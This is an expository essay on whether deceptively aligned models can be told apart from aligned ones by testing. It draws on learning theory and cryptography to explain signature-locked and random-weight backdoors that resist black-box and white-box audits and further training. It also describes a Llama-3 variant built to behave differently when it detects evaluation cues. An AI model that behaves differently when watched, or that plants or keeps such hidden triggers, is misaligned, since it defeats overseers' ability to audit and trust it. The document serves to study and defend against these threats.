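# Telling deceptive from aligned models by their behavior: what learning theory and cryptography allow

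## When an aligned and a deceptive model fit the same data

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and then acts on different aims once it detects signs that training is over. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the term; some researchers say "scheming" instead. Developers judge a model largely by checking its outputs on a set of inputs. A deceptive model gives the same outputs on those inputs as an aligned one would, so good behavior there doesn't show which kind of model it is.

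Two branches of theoretical computer science make this difficulty precise. Learning theory studies how much a set of examples establishes about the rule behind them. Cryptography studies what stays hidden from anyone with a realistic amount of computing time, even if they have enough information to find it with unlimited time.

### What a learner can guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook, start with a traveller on a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas taste good from their colour and softness. Any rule the traveller might end up with, a function from colour and softness to "tasty" or "not tasty", is a hypothesis. Papayas turn up in the market with certain frequencies, and those frequencies form the data distribution, D. The error of a hypothesis h under D is the probability that h gets a random papaya from the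 market wrong:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

where f is the correct labelling. Suppose a rule misjudges rock-hard green papayas and nothing else. If they make up 3% of the market, the rule has an error of 3%. If the market never stocks them, the rule has an error of zero, and it would still misjudge every one of them.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out what became the standard account of learning from such examples. In its modern form, a class of hypotheses is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm works for any chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ. Given enough random labelled examples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. This must hold for every distribution D and every correct rule in the class, and the number of examples may depend on ε and δ but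 not on D. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The textbook treats that as a separate requirement.

For a finite class H, the proof is short. A hypothesis with error above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing over the class, the chance that any such hypothesis fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With a thousand hypotheses, and both ε and δ at 1%, 1,152 examples suffice. The examples tend to rule out hypotheses with high error under D, but they never rule out a hypothesis with no error under D.

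Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Consider the rules on a number line that assign 1 to everything below some cutoff and 0 to everything else. A single point can get either label, but with two points, no cutoff gives the lower one 0 and the upper one 1, so the VC dimension is 1. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one. For rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, it is 4. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy and confidence grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

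### Two functions that no training set separates

Now let the inputs be strings of four bits. Suppose D gives probability 1/8 to each of the eight strings that begin with 0, and 0 to the rest. Let f output the last bit of its input. Let f* output the last bit when the string begins with 0, and the opposite of the last bit when it begins with 1.

| Input | Probability under D | f | f* |
|---|---|---|---|
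| 0000 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the labels come from f, a data set of m labelled examples has probability D(x₁)·D(x₂)·…·D(xₘ) when every label matches f, and zero otherwise. The same formula holds for f*. Since f* matches f on every string that D can produce, the two probabilities are equal for every data set. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between f and f* by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who starts out thinking f twice as likely as f* should still think so after eight million examples.

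A PAC guarantee does not rule out f*, because f* has zero error under D and so meets any accuracy requirement. Using a small class does not rule it out either. The class containing only f and f* has VC dimension 1, but the two functions disagree on half of all strings. If the class contains every function on four bits, 256 of them match f on the entire training half.

Valiant recognised this and accepted it. Teacher and learner must agree on nearly all natural inputs, but their "behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant". This standard is sensible for recognising elephants, Valiant's example, but poor for a model whose defections (outputs that depart from what an aligned model would do) all occur on unnatural inputs.

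The odds can still favour f for reasons other than the data. The rule for f is shorter, so a person who believes that training prefers short rules will lean towards f from the start. Their conclusion then depends entirely on that belief, which may lead them to the wrong answer for real models. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, raises as a main worry that many such preferences in training favour deception, because strategies that reason about consequences may be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

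A tester could tell the two functions apart with a single string that begins with 1, so the exact argument applies only while every test falls where they agree. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this can remain true however long testing continues. It describes a version of Llama-3, a language model from Meta, built to change its policy depending on whether it finds explicit marks of an evaluation in its input. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from an aligned baseline. Because this model was built deliberately, it is evidence that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. If f and f* disagree on a small share of the test inputs, the odds do change with testing, at a rate that depends on that share.

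### Differences that no efficient test finds

In the four-bit example, half of all strings expose f*. If only one 256-bit string exposes it, trial and error is hopeless because there are 2^256 strings to try. A tester might still find that string by a smarter method, and ruling that out requires cryptography.

Cryptographers call a procedure efficient if it runs in time polynomial in a security parameter n, which is often the length of a secret key. They call a probability negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n² is not. *Lecture 2* of a cryptography course at MIT (Kalai, 2025) gives the intuition that an efficient algorithm effectively cannot distinguish an event with negligible probability from one that never occurs.

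A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert: given the output for a random x, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. One candidate is raising a number to a power and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. For example, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. To recover the exponent from that remainder, a person can try all ten candidates. With a prime hundreds of digits long, computing the remainder is still quick, but Garg (2024), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, lists recovering the exponent among the problems that cryptographers conjecture to be intractable. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. An impossibility theorem that assumes one-way functions exist therefore depends on an unproven assumption.

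Valiant had already linked cryptography to learning. If a cipher is strong enough, an attacker who chooses messages and sees their encodings still cannot feasibly find a program that approximates it. This is equivalent to saying that no efficient algorithm can learn the cipher. The obstacle is computation time. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate functions, and for a single bit of output, the finite-class bound shows that about 9,300 examples are enough to determine a hypothesis with at most 1% error, with 99% confidence. But no efficient algorithm can find that hypothesis from the examples.

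Definitions of indistinguishability make the same distinction between information and computing time. Let X and Y be two random sources. A test receives a sample from one of them and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the gap between its probability of outputting 1 on X and its probability of outputting 1 on Y. X and Y are statistically indistinguishable if every test has a negligible advantage, however long it runs, and computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test does.

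The statistical distance between X and Y is half the sum, over all values v, of |P[X = v] − P[Y = v]|, and no test can have an advantage above it. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, so a test that sees one toss has an advantage of at most 0.01. Efficient tests can fail to distinguish two distributions even when the distance between them is large. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test distinguishes from truly random ones. Yet it can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings, so the statistical distance is at least 1 − 2^(−n), nearly the maximum. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always tell whether a string was generated or truly random.

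For trained models, the random sources are training procedures. Honest training starts from random numbers, so it produces a distribution over models, and tampered training produces another. Tampering is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can separate the two distributions noticeably better than chance, and statistically undetectable if no test at all can.

### A backdoor as a stand-in for deception

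A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its output on certain inputs, called triggers, and leaves its output nearly unchanged on the rest. The trigger rule is the function that determines which inputs are triggers. In the four-bit example, the rule is "the first bit is 1". A person usually inserts the backdoor, for example by replacing a small part of a language model's training data so that a secret password changes what the model does.

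*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors to reason about deception. In its mapping, D is the training distribution, f is the fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* defects. Mathematicians can then study a vague worry about deception as a question about two functions.

It also assumes an attacker, which real training doesn't have. The Alignment Research Center describes this as modelling the training process as an adversary, and Hilton calls it a worst-case assumption in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work. A defence that beats every attacker of some kind also works for ordinary training, provided training obeys the limits on that kind of attacker. But if an attack beats every defender, we know only that some model would escape, and not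 whether training ever produces a model like it.

### What the tester must do and what the tester may see

Claims about "detecting backdoors" often run together four tasks.

| Task | The tester receives | The tester must produce | In the four-bit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | A model | Yes or no | Say whether the model is f or f* |
| Flag a trigger | A model and one input | Yes or no for that input | Answer yes for f* and 1010 |
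| Reconstruct the trigger rule | A model, or inputs with labels | A function that picks out the triggers | "The first bit is 1" |
| Remove the effect | A model, perhaps with an input | A clean output or a clean model | Set the first bit to 0, then run the model |

The Alignment Research Center distinguishes static detection, in which the tester judges a model without considering a particular input, from dynamic detection, in which the tester judges an input as it arrives. An operator who can flag triggers can block them without determining whether the model is deceptive. But being able to flag triggers does not by itself expose a backdoored model, because the tester may have no trigger to flag.

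Reconstructing the trigger rule is a learning problem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a defender tries to learn the rule from inputs with yes-or-no labels. The rule holds when the input contains every string in a fixed set of one to ten strings. The labels come from the attacker's specification in one version of the experiment and from the backdoored model's behavior in the other, which uses Piccolo, a method that searches for likely triggers. A defender who learns the rule can also flag triggers.

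Mitigation, or removing the effect, doesn't require this knowledge about the model. An operator who overwrites the first bit with 0 gets the right answer from both f and f* without learning which one is running. However, the operator has to know that the right answer doesn't depend on the first bit, and real tasks seldom have a part of the input that is known to be irrelevant.

How hard each task is depends on what the tester can see. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can choose inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the tester has the model's complete description, including its architecture and weights. White-box access includes black-box access, since anyone who has the weights can run the model. A tester with training-process access knows how the model was made,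 including its data, code, random numbers and intermediate versions. With f*, a black-box tester can query 1000, and a white-box tester can read the branch on the first bit. A tester with the training data can see that no example begins with 1, and so knows to test inputs that do.

These boundaries vary between papers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) counts the training data as part of the white-box view. A result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is a good reason to keep the training process separate. They show that, for certain kinds of model and under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and, by controlling only the random numbers, plant a backdoor that no efficient white-box test detects. An auditor with the weights, the code and every training example could still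 have no efficient way to find the backdoor, because the tampering lies in the random numbers.

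## A backdoor locked by a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* opens with the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans, given an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on applications it had held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor so that a small edit, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, gets any application approved, and it sells customers the edit they need. The paper's main black-box theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, Snoogle can plant such a backdoor in any model, and no efficient test that only runs the model will detect it.

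### What counts as a hidden backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor relative to an honest training algorithm, Train. The attacker has two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor takes data and returns a model, as Train does, but it also returns a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x on which the model's answer changes. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, the attacker also chooses which extreme the output goes to.

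In the example, Backdoor is Snoogle's training run, Activate is the service it sells, and each edited application is a trigger.

Let h be a model from Train and h̃ a model from Backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every data distribution, every efficient tester with black-box access has only a negligible advantage in telling h from h̃.

A simple password meets this definition when inputs are strings of bits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model checks whether the lowest-order bits of the input contain a secret string. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. A tester who makes a billion billion queries has less than one chance in 10^20 of finding a random 128-bit password, and until then the model answers exactly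 as the clean model would. This backdoor requires no cryptographic assumption.

The password has two other weaknesses. Anyone who reads the model's code can find and use it, and a customer who buys one edited application learns the password and can resell it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a non-replicable backdoor to rule out resale. Someone who can request as many triggers as they like must be no better at making a new one than someone who has only the model. The definition compares these two people because even ordinary models have adversarial examples, inputs where a tiny change flips the answer, and anyone might find those.

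### The signature as a lock

A digital signature scheme fixes both weaknesses. The signer generates a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. Sign(sk, m) produces a signature σ on a message m, and Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects it. Suppose an efficient forger has vk and can ask for signatures on any messages. The scheme is unforgeable if the forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer did not supply. The theorem uses the strong version, in which a new signature on a message the signer has already signed also counts as a forgery.

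A simple scheme shows how a one-way function can make signatures hard to forge. Let g be a one-way function. The signer picks two random strings, s₀ and s₁, and publishes g(s₀) and g(s₁). To sign the bit 0, the signer reveals s₀, and anyone can apply g to it and compare the result with the published g(s₀). To forge a signature on the bit 1, a forger would have to find an input that g maps to g(s₁), which means inverting g. This scheme can sign only one bit, once, but Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel showed that one-way functions are also enough for schemes without those limits.

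Snoogle now trains an honest model h, generates a pair of keys, and treats each input as three pieces: most of the application, w; a single bit, y; and n bits that may or may not be a signature, σ. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

If +1 means "approve", Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0), and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The model contains vk but not sk, so its code does not reveal the key needed to make triggers.

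The input has to be long enough for n + 1 bits to be a small change. A short loan form would hardly be long enough, but an image is. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, hid 64-byte signatures in the lowest-order bits of 32-by-32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each. When the signature was misplaced by even one pixel, the classifier was right 92.29% of the time, the same as a clean model. With the signature in the right place, accuracy fell to 0.80%. However, with a longer type of signature on larger images, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. The definition of undetectability considers only the model's outputs, so a tester might still detect the backdoor by timing the answers.

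### Why finding a trigger means forging a signature

The proof turns any successful tester into a forger. Suppose an efficient tester has probability p of querying an input on which h̃ and h differ. They can differ only where Verify accepts, so that input contains a valid signature. Someone who knows only vk could then proceed as follows:

1. Run Train to get an honest model h.
2. Attach a verification step that uses vk, which gives exactly Snoogle's h̃.
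3. Run the tester on this model and record its queries.
4. Apply Verify to each query and output one that passes.

Every step is efficient, and the procedure forges a signature with probability p, so p must be negligible if the scheme is unforgeable. The tester gets identical answers from h and h̃ until it hits such an input, so its advantage is at most p, and the backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable.

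The bank's accuracy test is a special case, because drawing random applications is an efficient way to choose inputs. The test therefore almost never hits a trigger, and the error of h̃ under the data distribution differs negligibly from h's. Unlike in the four-bit example, no efficient way of choosing inputs does better than random draws, except with negligible probability.

Non-replicability follows in a similar way. A customer who has bought a thousand signed applications and makes a new one has forged a signature. If the customer instead finds some other small edit that changes the answer, that edit exploits an ordinary weakness in h. The purchases were unnecessary for finding it, because the customer could have generated a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into the model, and signed practice applications without buying any. Intercepting one signed application also does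 not help an auditor construct another, because the signature covers w and changing the applicant's name makes it invalid. The white-box backdoors in the same paper lack non-replicability. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved it together with white-box undetectability, for models that developers obfuscate before release.

### Seeing the lock without having the key

Someone who reads the model may be able to detect this backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make no attempt to hide the verification step. But even with the full description of h̃, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from h. The same proof shows this, because the forger in it already had vk and the whole of h̃.

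A white-box reader who recognises the signature check can do all four of the tasks set out earlier. They can conclude that the model has a backdoor, flag a trigger by running Verify on each application as it arrives, identify the trigger rule ("Verify accepts"), and remove the effect by deleting the check. However, they cannot produce a trigger. Because undetectable backdoors exist, Christiano and colleagues study dynamic detection, where the defender already has an input to judge.

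An auditor can search long and skilfully for inputs that cause bad behavior and still miss a backdoor that is in plain view in the model's code. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the auditor used the weights to guide it. An auditor who can edit the model would do better to force the signature check to return "accept" and watch what the model does next.

All this assumes that the reader recognises the signature check. A network of threshold units can compute any Boolean circuit, so an attacker can build the check into the weights alongside h. Four layers are enough for certain lattice-based signature schemes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the result would look more like a naturally trained network, but they do not prove that inspection would miss the check.

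Moving the check into a network also creates a gap in the security argument, because the theorem is about inputs made of bits and real networks accept any numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest reading each bit from the sign of a number, which works if the network can make a hard cut at zero. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, x) and cannot make such a cut because their outputs vary continuously. Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, on the security of ciphers built as networks, gives a small example of the danger. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) acts as a three-bit password check, since it outputs 1 on the bits 101 and 0 on the other seven strings. A tester who may enter other numbers can start from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and add 3 to one coordinate at a time. The output is positive exactly when the password has a 1 in that position. For a 128-bit password, the same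 approach takes 128 queries instead of up to 2^128.

A signature check has no secret to steal, but it might accept a fake signature made of fractional numbers. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the published paper behind the talk, gives a repair that adds a constant number of layers and a modest number of units. The repair pushes most inputs to 0 or 1 and forces the output to zero when any input is too close to the midpoint between them. Anyone who fools the repaired check with fractional numbers can also forge an ordinary signature, so the original proof holds again. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has since described a floating-point attack on the AES cipher with this protection. The attack did not target a signature check, but it is a reason for caution about how far a proof for exact real numbers applies to computer arithmetic.

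Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a lock in a network's weights by accident. Shamir reports that attempts to train networks to compute AES from examples have always failed, because a good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training relies on. But a model that can write and run code could use code to check a signature, without having learned the computation in its weights.

### What further training does to it

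Suppose the bank suspects nothing but trains the model further on this year's applications. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of a loss with respect to that weight, so if every derivative is zero, no weight changes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call such a network persistent. They prove that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. The new network is roughly three times the size and one layer deeper.

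The construction uses three copies of the network and adds a final unit that outputs the majority of their 0-or-1 answers. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's answer, so the majority stays the same. The final unit outputs 1 when the three answers add up to at least 3/2. Since they always add up to 0 or 3, a small change to one of the final unit's own weights doesn't alter the output either. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so its derivative with respect to every weight is zero.

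This proves that gradient descent is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. But the construction is a poor disguise, because the bank's training would have no effect on any part of the network, and the bank would presumably notice. The construction also depends on units that jump between 0 and 1, whereas people train networks with units that respond gradually so that the derivatives are informative. Finally, the proof covers only losses that depend on the weights solely through the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still change the weights and could eventually damage the signature check.

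A less formal argument in the same paper is more worrying for the bank, because it implies that the backdoor could survive training that visibly improves the model. The bank cannot make triggers, so the signature check rejects every application in the bank's training data. If the check ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, the derivatives for the weights inside it are zero on all of that data, while the rest of the network keeps learning.

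These results do not settle whether other backdoors survive further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open how far their white-box backdoors can be made to persist. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that the survival of backdoors trained into language models varies with trigger design and fine-tuning method. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links survival to the backdoor's initial strength and to how the gradients of the harmless training align with those of the backdoor.

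Training a new model can remove a backdoor that survives adjustments to the old one. In distillation, a developer trains a fresh network to imitate the old one's answers. Ngo and colleagues, who also use the signature check as a watermark to prove ownership of a model, acknowledge that the check survives fine-tuning but not distillation. By the undetectability proof, a developer who uses only the model's answers almost never sees one that differs from h's, so the new network comes out as it would have if the developer had distilled h itself. The bank would have to pay for another training run. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that removal can sometimes take less computation than retraining, again without detecting the backdoor, if the correct labels have enough mathematical structure.

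## Backdoors hidden in random weights

The signature check is an extra part, so someone who reads the weights may recognise it. To survive a full inspection, a backdoor must leave weights that honest training could plausibly have produced. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how to do this for certain networks by hiding the backdoor in numbers that the training algorithm draws at random and never changes.

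### A secret direction in the random numbers

Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, produces a network with one hidden layer. For an input x made of d numbers, the network outputs

h(x) = sign( w₁·cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) ).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries of g and x. Each g is a list of d random numbers from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and each b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w, which determine how much each cosine, or feature, counts. For the bank, +1 again means "approve".

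Snoogle tampers only with the g's. It first picks a secret key k, a list of d numbers, most of them zero. It then draws every g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5.

To change the answer on an application x, Snoogle submits x + k. Adding 3.5 inside the brackets moves the cosine through three and a half turns, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.2) is 0.309 and cos(2π × 3.7) is −0.309. Every feature changes sign, so a total of −1.4 becomes about +1.4, and a refusal becomes an approval. This works for any weights w that training produces, unless the total is so close to zero that small errors determine its sign.

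For any ε > 0, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a version of the key that changes only about d^ε of the input's d entries, or 100 entries when d = 10,000 and ε = 1/2. But the key is easy to steal, because a customer who sees both x and x + k can subtract x to get k, then use it to change the answer on any other application.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one has no check that an auditor could delete, because the network processes triggers with the same multiplications and cosines as every other input.

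### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The tampered g's look like ordinary Gaussian vectors in most directions, but along the key they cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who looked along the key would see the layers immediately, but that direction is hard to find in a space with many dimensions.

The continuous learning-with-errors problem makes this difficulty precise. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. The solver must determine whether the z values are random and independent of the y vectors, or whether each z was computed using the same secret vector s, by adding a small error to ⟨y, s⟩ and dropping the whole-number part.

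Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built much of post-quantum cryptography on that belief.

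Someone who had a detector for Snoogle's backdoor could solve the problem as follows:

1. Keep only the pairs in which z is very close to 1/2, and throw the z's away. If z had nothing to do with y, the remaining y's are still ordinary Gaussian vectors. If z followed the rule, they lie on pancakes.
2. Lengthen each y with independent Gaussian entries, in the same randomly chosen positions each time, so that the secret direction becomes sparse.
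3. Use the results as g₁ to gₘ, draw the b's, and train the weights w honestly.
4. Give the finished network to the detector.

The network is just like an honest trainer's in one case and just like Snoogle's in the other, so a detector with any noticeable advantage at telling them apart has the same advantage at continuous learning with errors. This holds for every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Seeing the training data doesn't help the detector, because the procedure works with any data.

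The backdoor is undetectable only in the computational sense. A tester with unlimited time could search for a direction along which all the g's land near half-integers, which weights sampled without a backdoor almost never have.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* builds this backdoor with just two standard Python numerical libraries, and reports statistical tests that found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones. Those tests add little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, since a few standard tests can miss a difference that a cleverer one would find. The case for undetectability rests on the lattice argument, which the implementation doesn't attempt to reproduce.

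Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also give a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The tampered weight vectors vary slightly more along one secret, sparse direction than untampered ones would. Adding a multiple of that direction to the network's input widens the spread of the values reaching the ReLU units. Because these units set negative values to zero, a wider spread raises their average output and can push the total over the network's threshold.

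Detecting this backdoor means solving sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a collection of random vectors has such a direction. Sparse PCA is presumed hard because it is presumed hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. The guarantee is weaker than for Fourier features because an efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

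A client could block both attacks by supplying the random numbers, or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers jointly. That protects a client who is only buying computing time. If the client also depends on the trainer's expertise, the trainer chooses the algorithm too, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case open.

### What the key is worth

A hidden key is useful only if its owner can do something that other people can't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argued that their key needs far smaller edits than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they didn't analyse what a determined outsider could find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an outsider can efficiently do better than the owner of the Fourier-feature key, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ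 and Sam Gunn. A bank using such a network should therefore worry about ordinary adversarial examples at least as much as about whoever holds the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the result the key gives with the best result that can be found efficiently without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives a better result. They build a backdoor that has provably very large strength and that even a tester with unlimited time can barely detect.

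The backdoor causes the opposite failure to an ordinary adversarial example, making the network give two different inputs almost identical outputs. This matters for a system that converts images into lists of numbers and treats two images as a match if their lists are close. The owner of the key can produce false matches, but only between an input and the same input with a fixed pattern added.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

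- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression of this kind is common because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The limit on later layers ensures that any collision comes from the first layer, where the security proof applies. It is also essential that inputs be whole numbers. A has more columns than rows, so if fractions were allowed, simple algebra would quickly find a nonzero list of them that A turns into zeros, and adding that list to any input would give a collision.

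Most networks in use don't meet these constraints. Developers usually train the first layer along with the rest. Ordinary ReLU units turn all negative numbers into 0, which merges distinct points. "Leaky" ReLUs are allowed because they instead multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. A classifier that narrows to ten outputs in its last layer breaks the limit on shrinking.

### Hiding a collision in a random matrix

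The trainer picks the key z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. They then draw each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is almost zero. Everything else about training stays the same. Because Az is almost zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost Ax for any input x, so x and x + z collide.

The number of such patterns that an honest matrix has by chance determines how close to zero the trainer can make the inner products. The inner product of z with an honest row is typically about √n in size. For a small number κ, the chance that it is smaller than κ√n is roughly κ, and the chance that this happens in all m rows is roughly κ^m. Since there are 2^n possible patterns, about 2^n·κ^m of them meet this bound in an honest matrix on average. That average stays above one until κ falls to about 2^(−n/m). The trainer sets κ near this limit,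 where honest matrices still tend to contain such patterns.

Choosing z first slightly distorts the distribution of A. A matrix with twice the average number of these patterns is twice as likely to come up as in honest training, because twice as many choices of z could have produced it. If every matrix had the same number of patterns, there would be no distortion. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from matrix to matrix, so the statistical (total variation) distance between honest and tampered networks is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

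Suppose the input is an image of 10,000 pixels and the first layer reduces it to 100 numbers. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the values below show only the scale.

| Quantity | Formula | n = 10,000, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between honest and tampered networks | √(m/n) | 0.1 |
| Gap after the first layer when a random ±1 pattern is added | √(nm) | 1,000 |
| Gap after the first layer when the key is added | √(nm) / 2^(n/m) | 8 × 10^(−28) |
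| Strength, before any loss in later layers | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) | 1.3 × 10^27 |

A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable because the distance shrinks towards zero as n/m grows, but this is a weaker standard than the one in the earlier definition. They also show that adding up the squares of all the weights in A gives a quick test with a slight advantage. In this example, A has a million weights, and the sum averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices and about 999,900 for tampered ones. The sum typically varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so a tester who guesses from it would be right about 51.4% of the time. No test can beat this advantage by more than a logarithmic factor.

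That protection applies to a single model. If a trainer sold 800 networks and tampered with each one independently, a tester could add up the 800 sums. The total would fall short by about twice its typical variation, which would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The backdoor's strength depends on a lattice assumption similar to the one behind the Fourier-feature result, and later layers can reduce that strength. With leaky units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01, each layer can lower the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. Ten such layers would reduce the guarantee to about 10^7, even if their weight matrices caused no further loss, and fourteen would eliminate it. A deeper network might still have a strong backdoor, but the theorem wouldn't prove it.

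The paper's experiments are small and fall outside the range where the theorem is informative. One network compresses clothing images from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For this network, n/m is only about 3, the distance formula gives 0.57, and the guaranteed strength is below 1. The network does show that the constraints leave room for useful learning, because a simple classifier using its outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

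Another experiment, with n = 100 and m = 10, compared the key with three search algorithms. The key gave a gap of 1.6 × 10^(−10), while the best algorithm reached 0.03. But the trainer had made the key about a million times more precise than 2^(−n/m). Untampered matrices almost never contain such a pattern by chance, so a tester with unlimited time could detect the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they leave the question open.

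### Whether a flaw was planted and whether it exists

If honest and tampered networks have nearly the same distribution, honest networks must contain colliding pairs too. Every tampered network contains a pair as close as the one the key produces. A tester with unlimited time could check any network for such a pair, so if honest networks contained one much less often, the tester could tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. The share of honest networks without such a pair is therefore at most the statistical distance, which is of order 0.1 in the example. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing a pair. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use this knowledge to prove ownership, because anyone can run the model on z and on a list of zeros and see that the outputs almost match.

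Whether a model has bad inputs is a separate question from whether someone planted them. A tester can learn almost nothing from the weights about whether someone planted a collision, however long they study them, and needs to know how the trainer drew the random numbers. The tester can assume without inspection that the network has colliding inputs, since nearly every network of this kind does. If the client supplies the random numbers, the collisions remain, but nobody knows one and, under the lattice assumption, nobody can efficiently find one.

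The signature backdoor's triggers exist only because Snoogle added the check, so proof of honest training would also show that those triggers are absent. For the random matrix, proof of honest training would show only that the trainer has no key, not that the triggers are absent.

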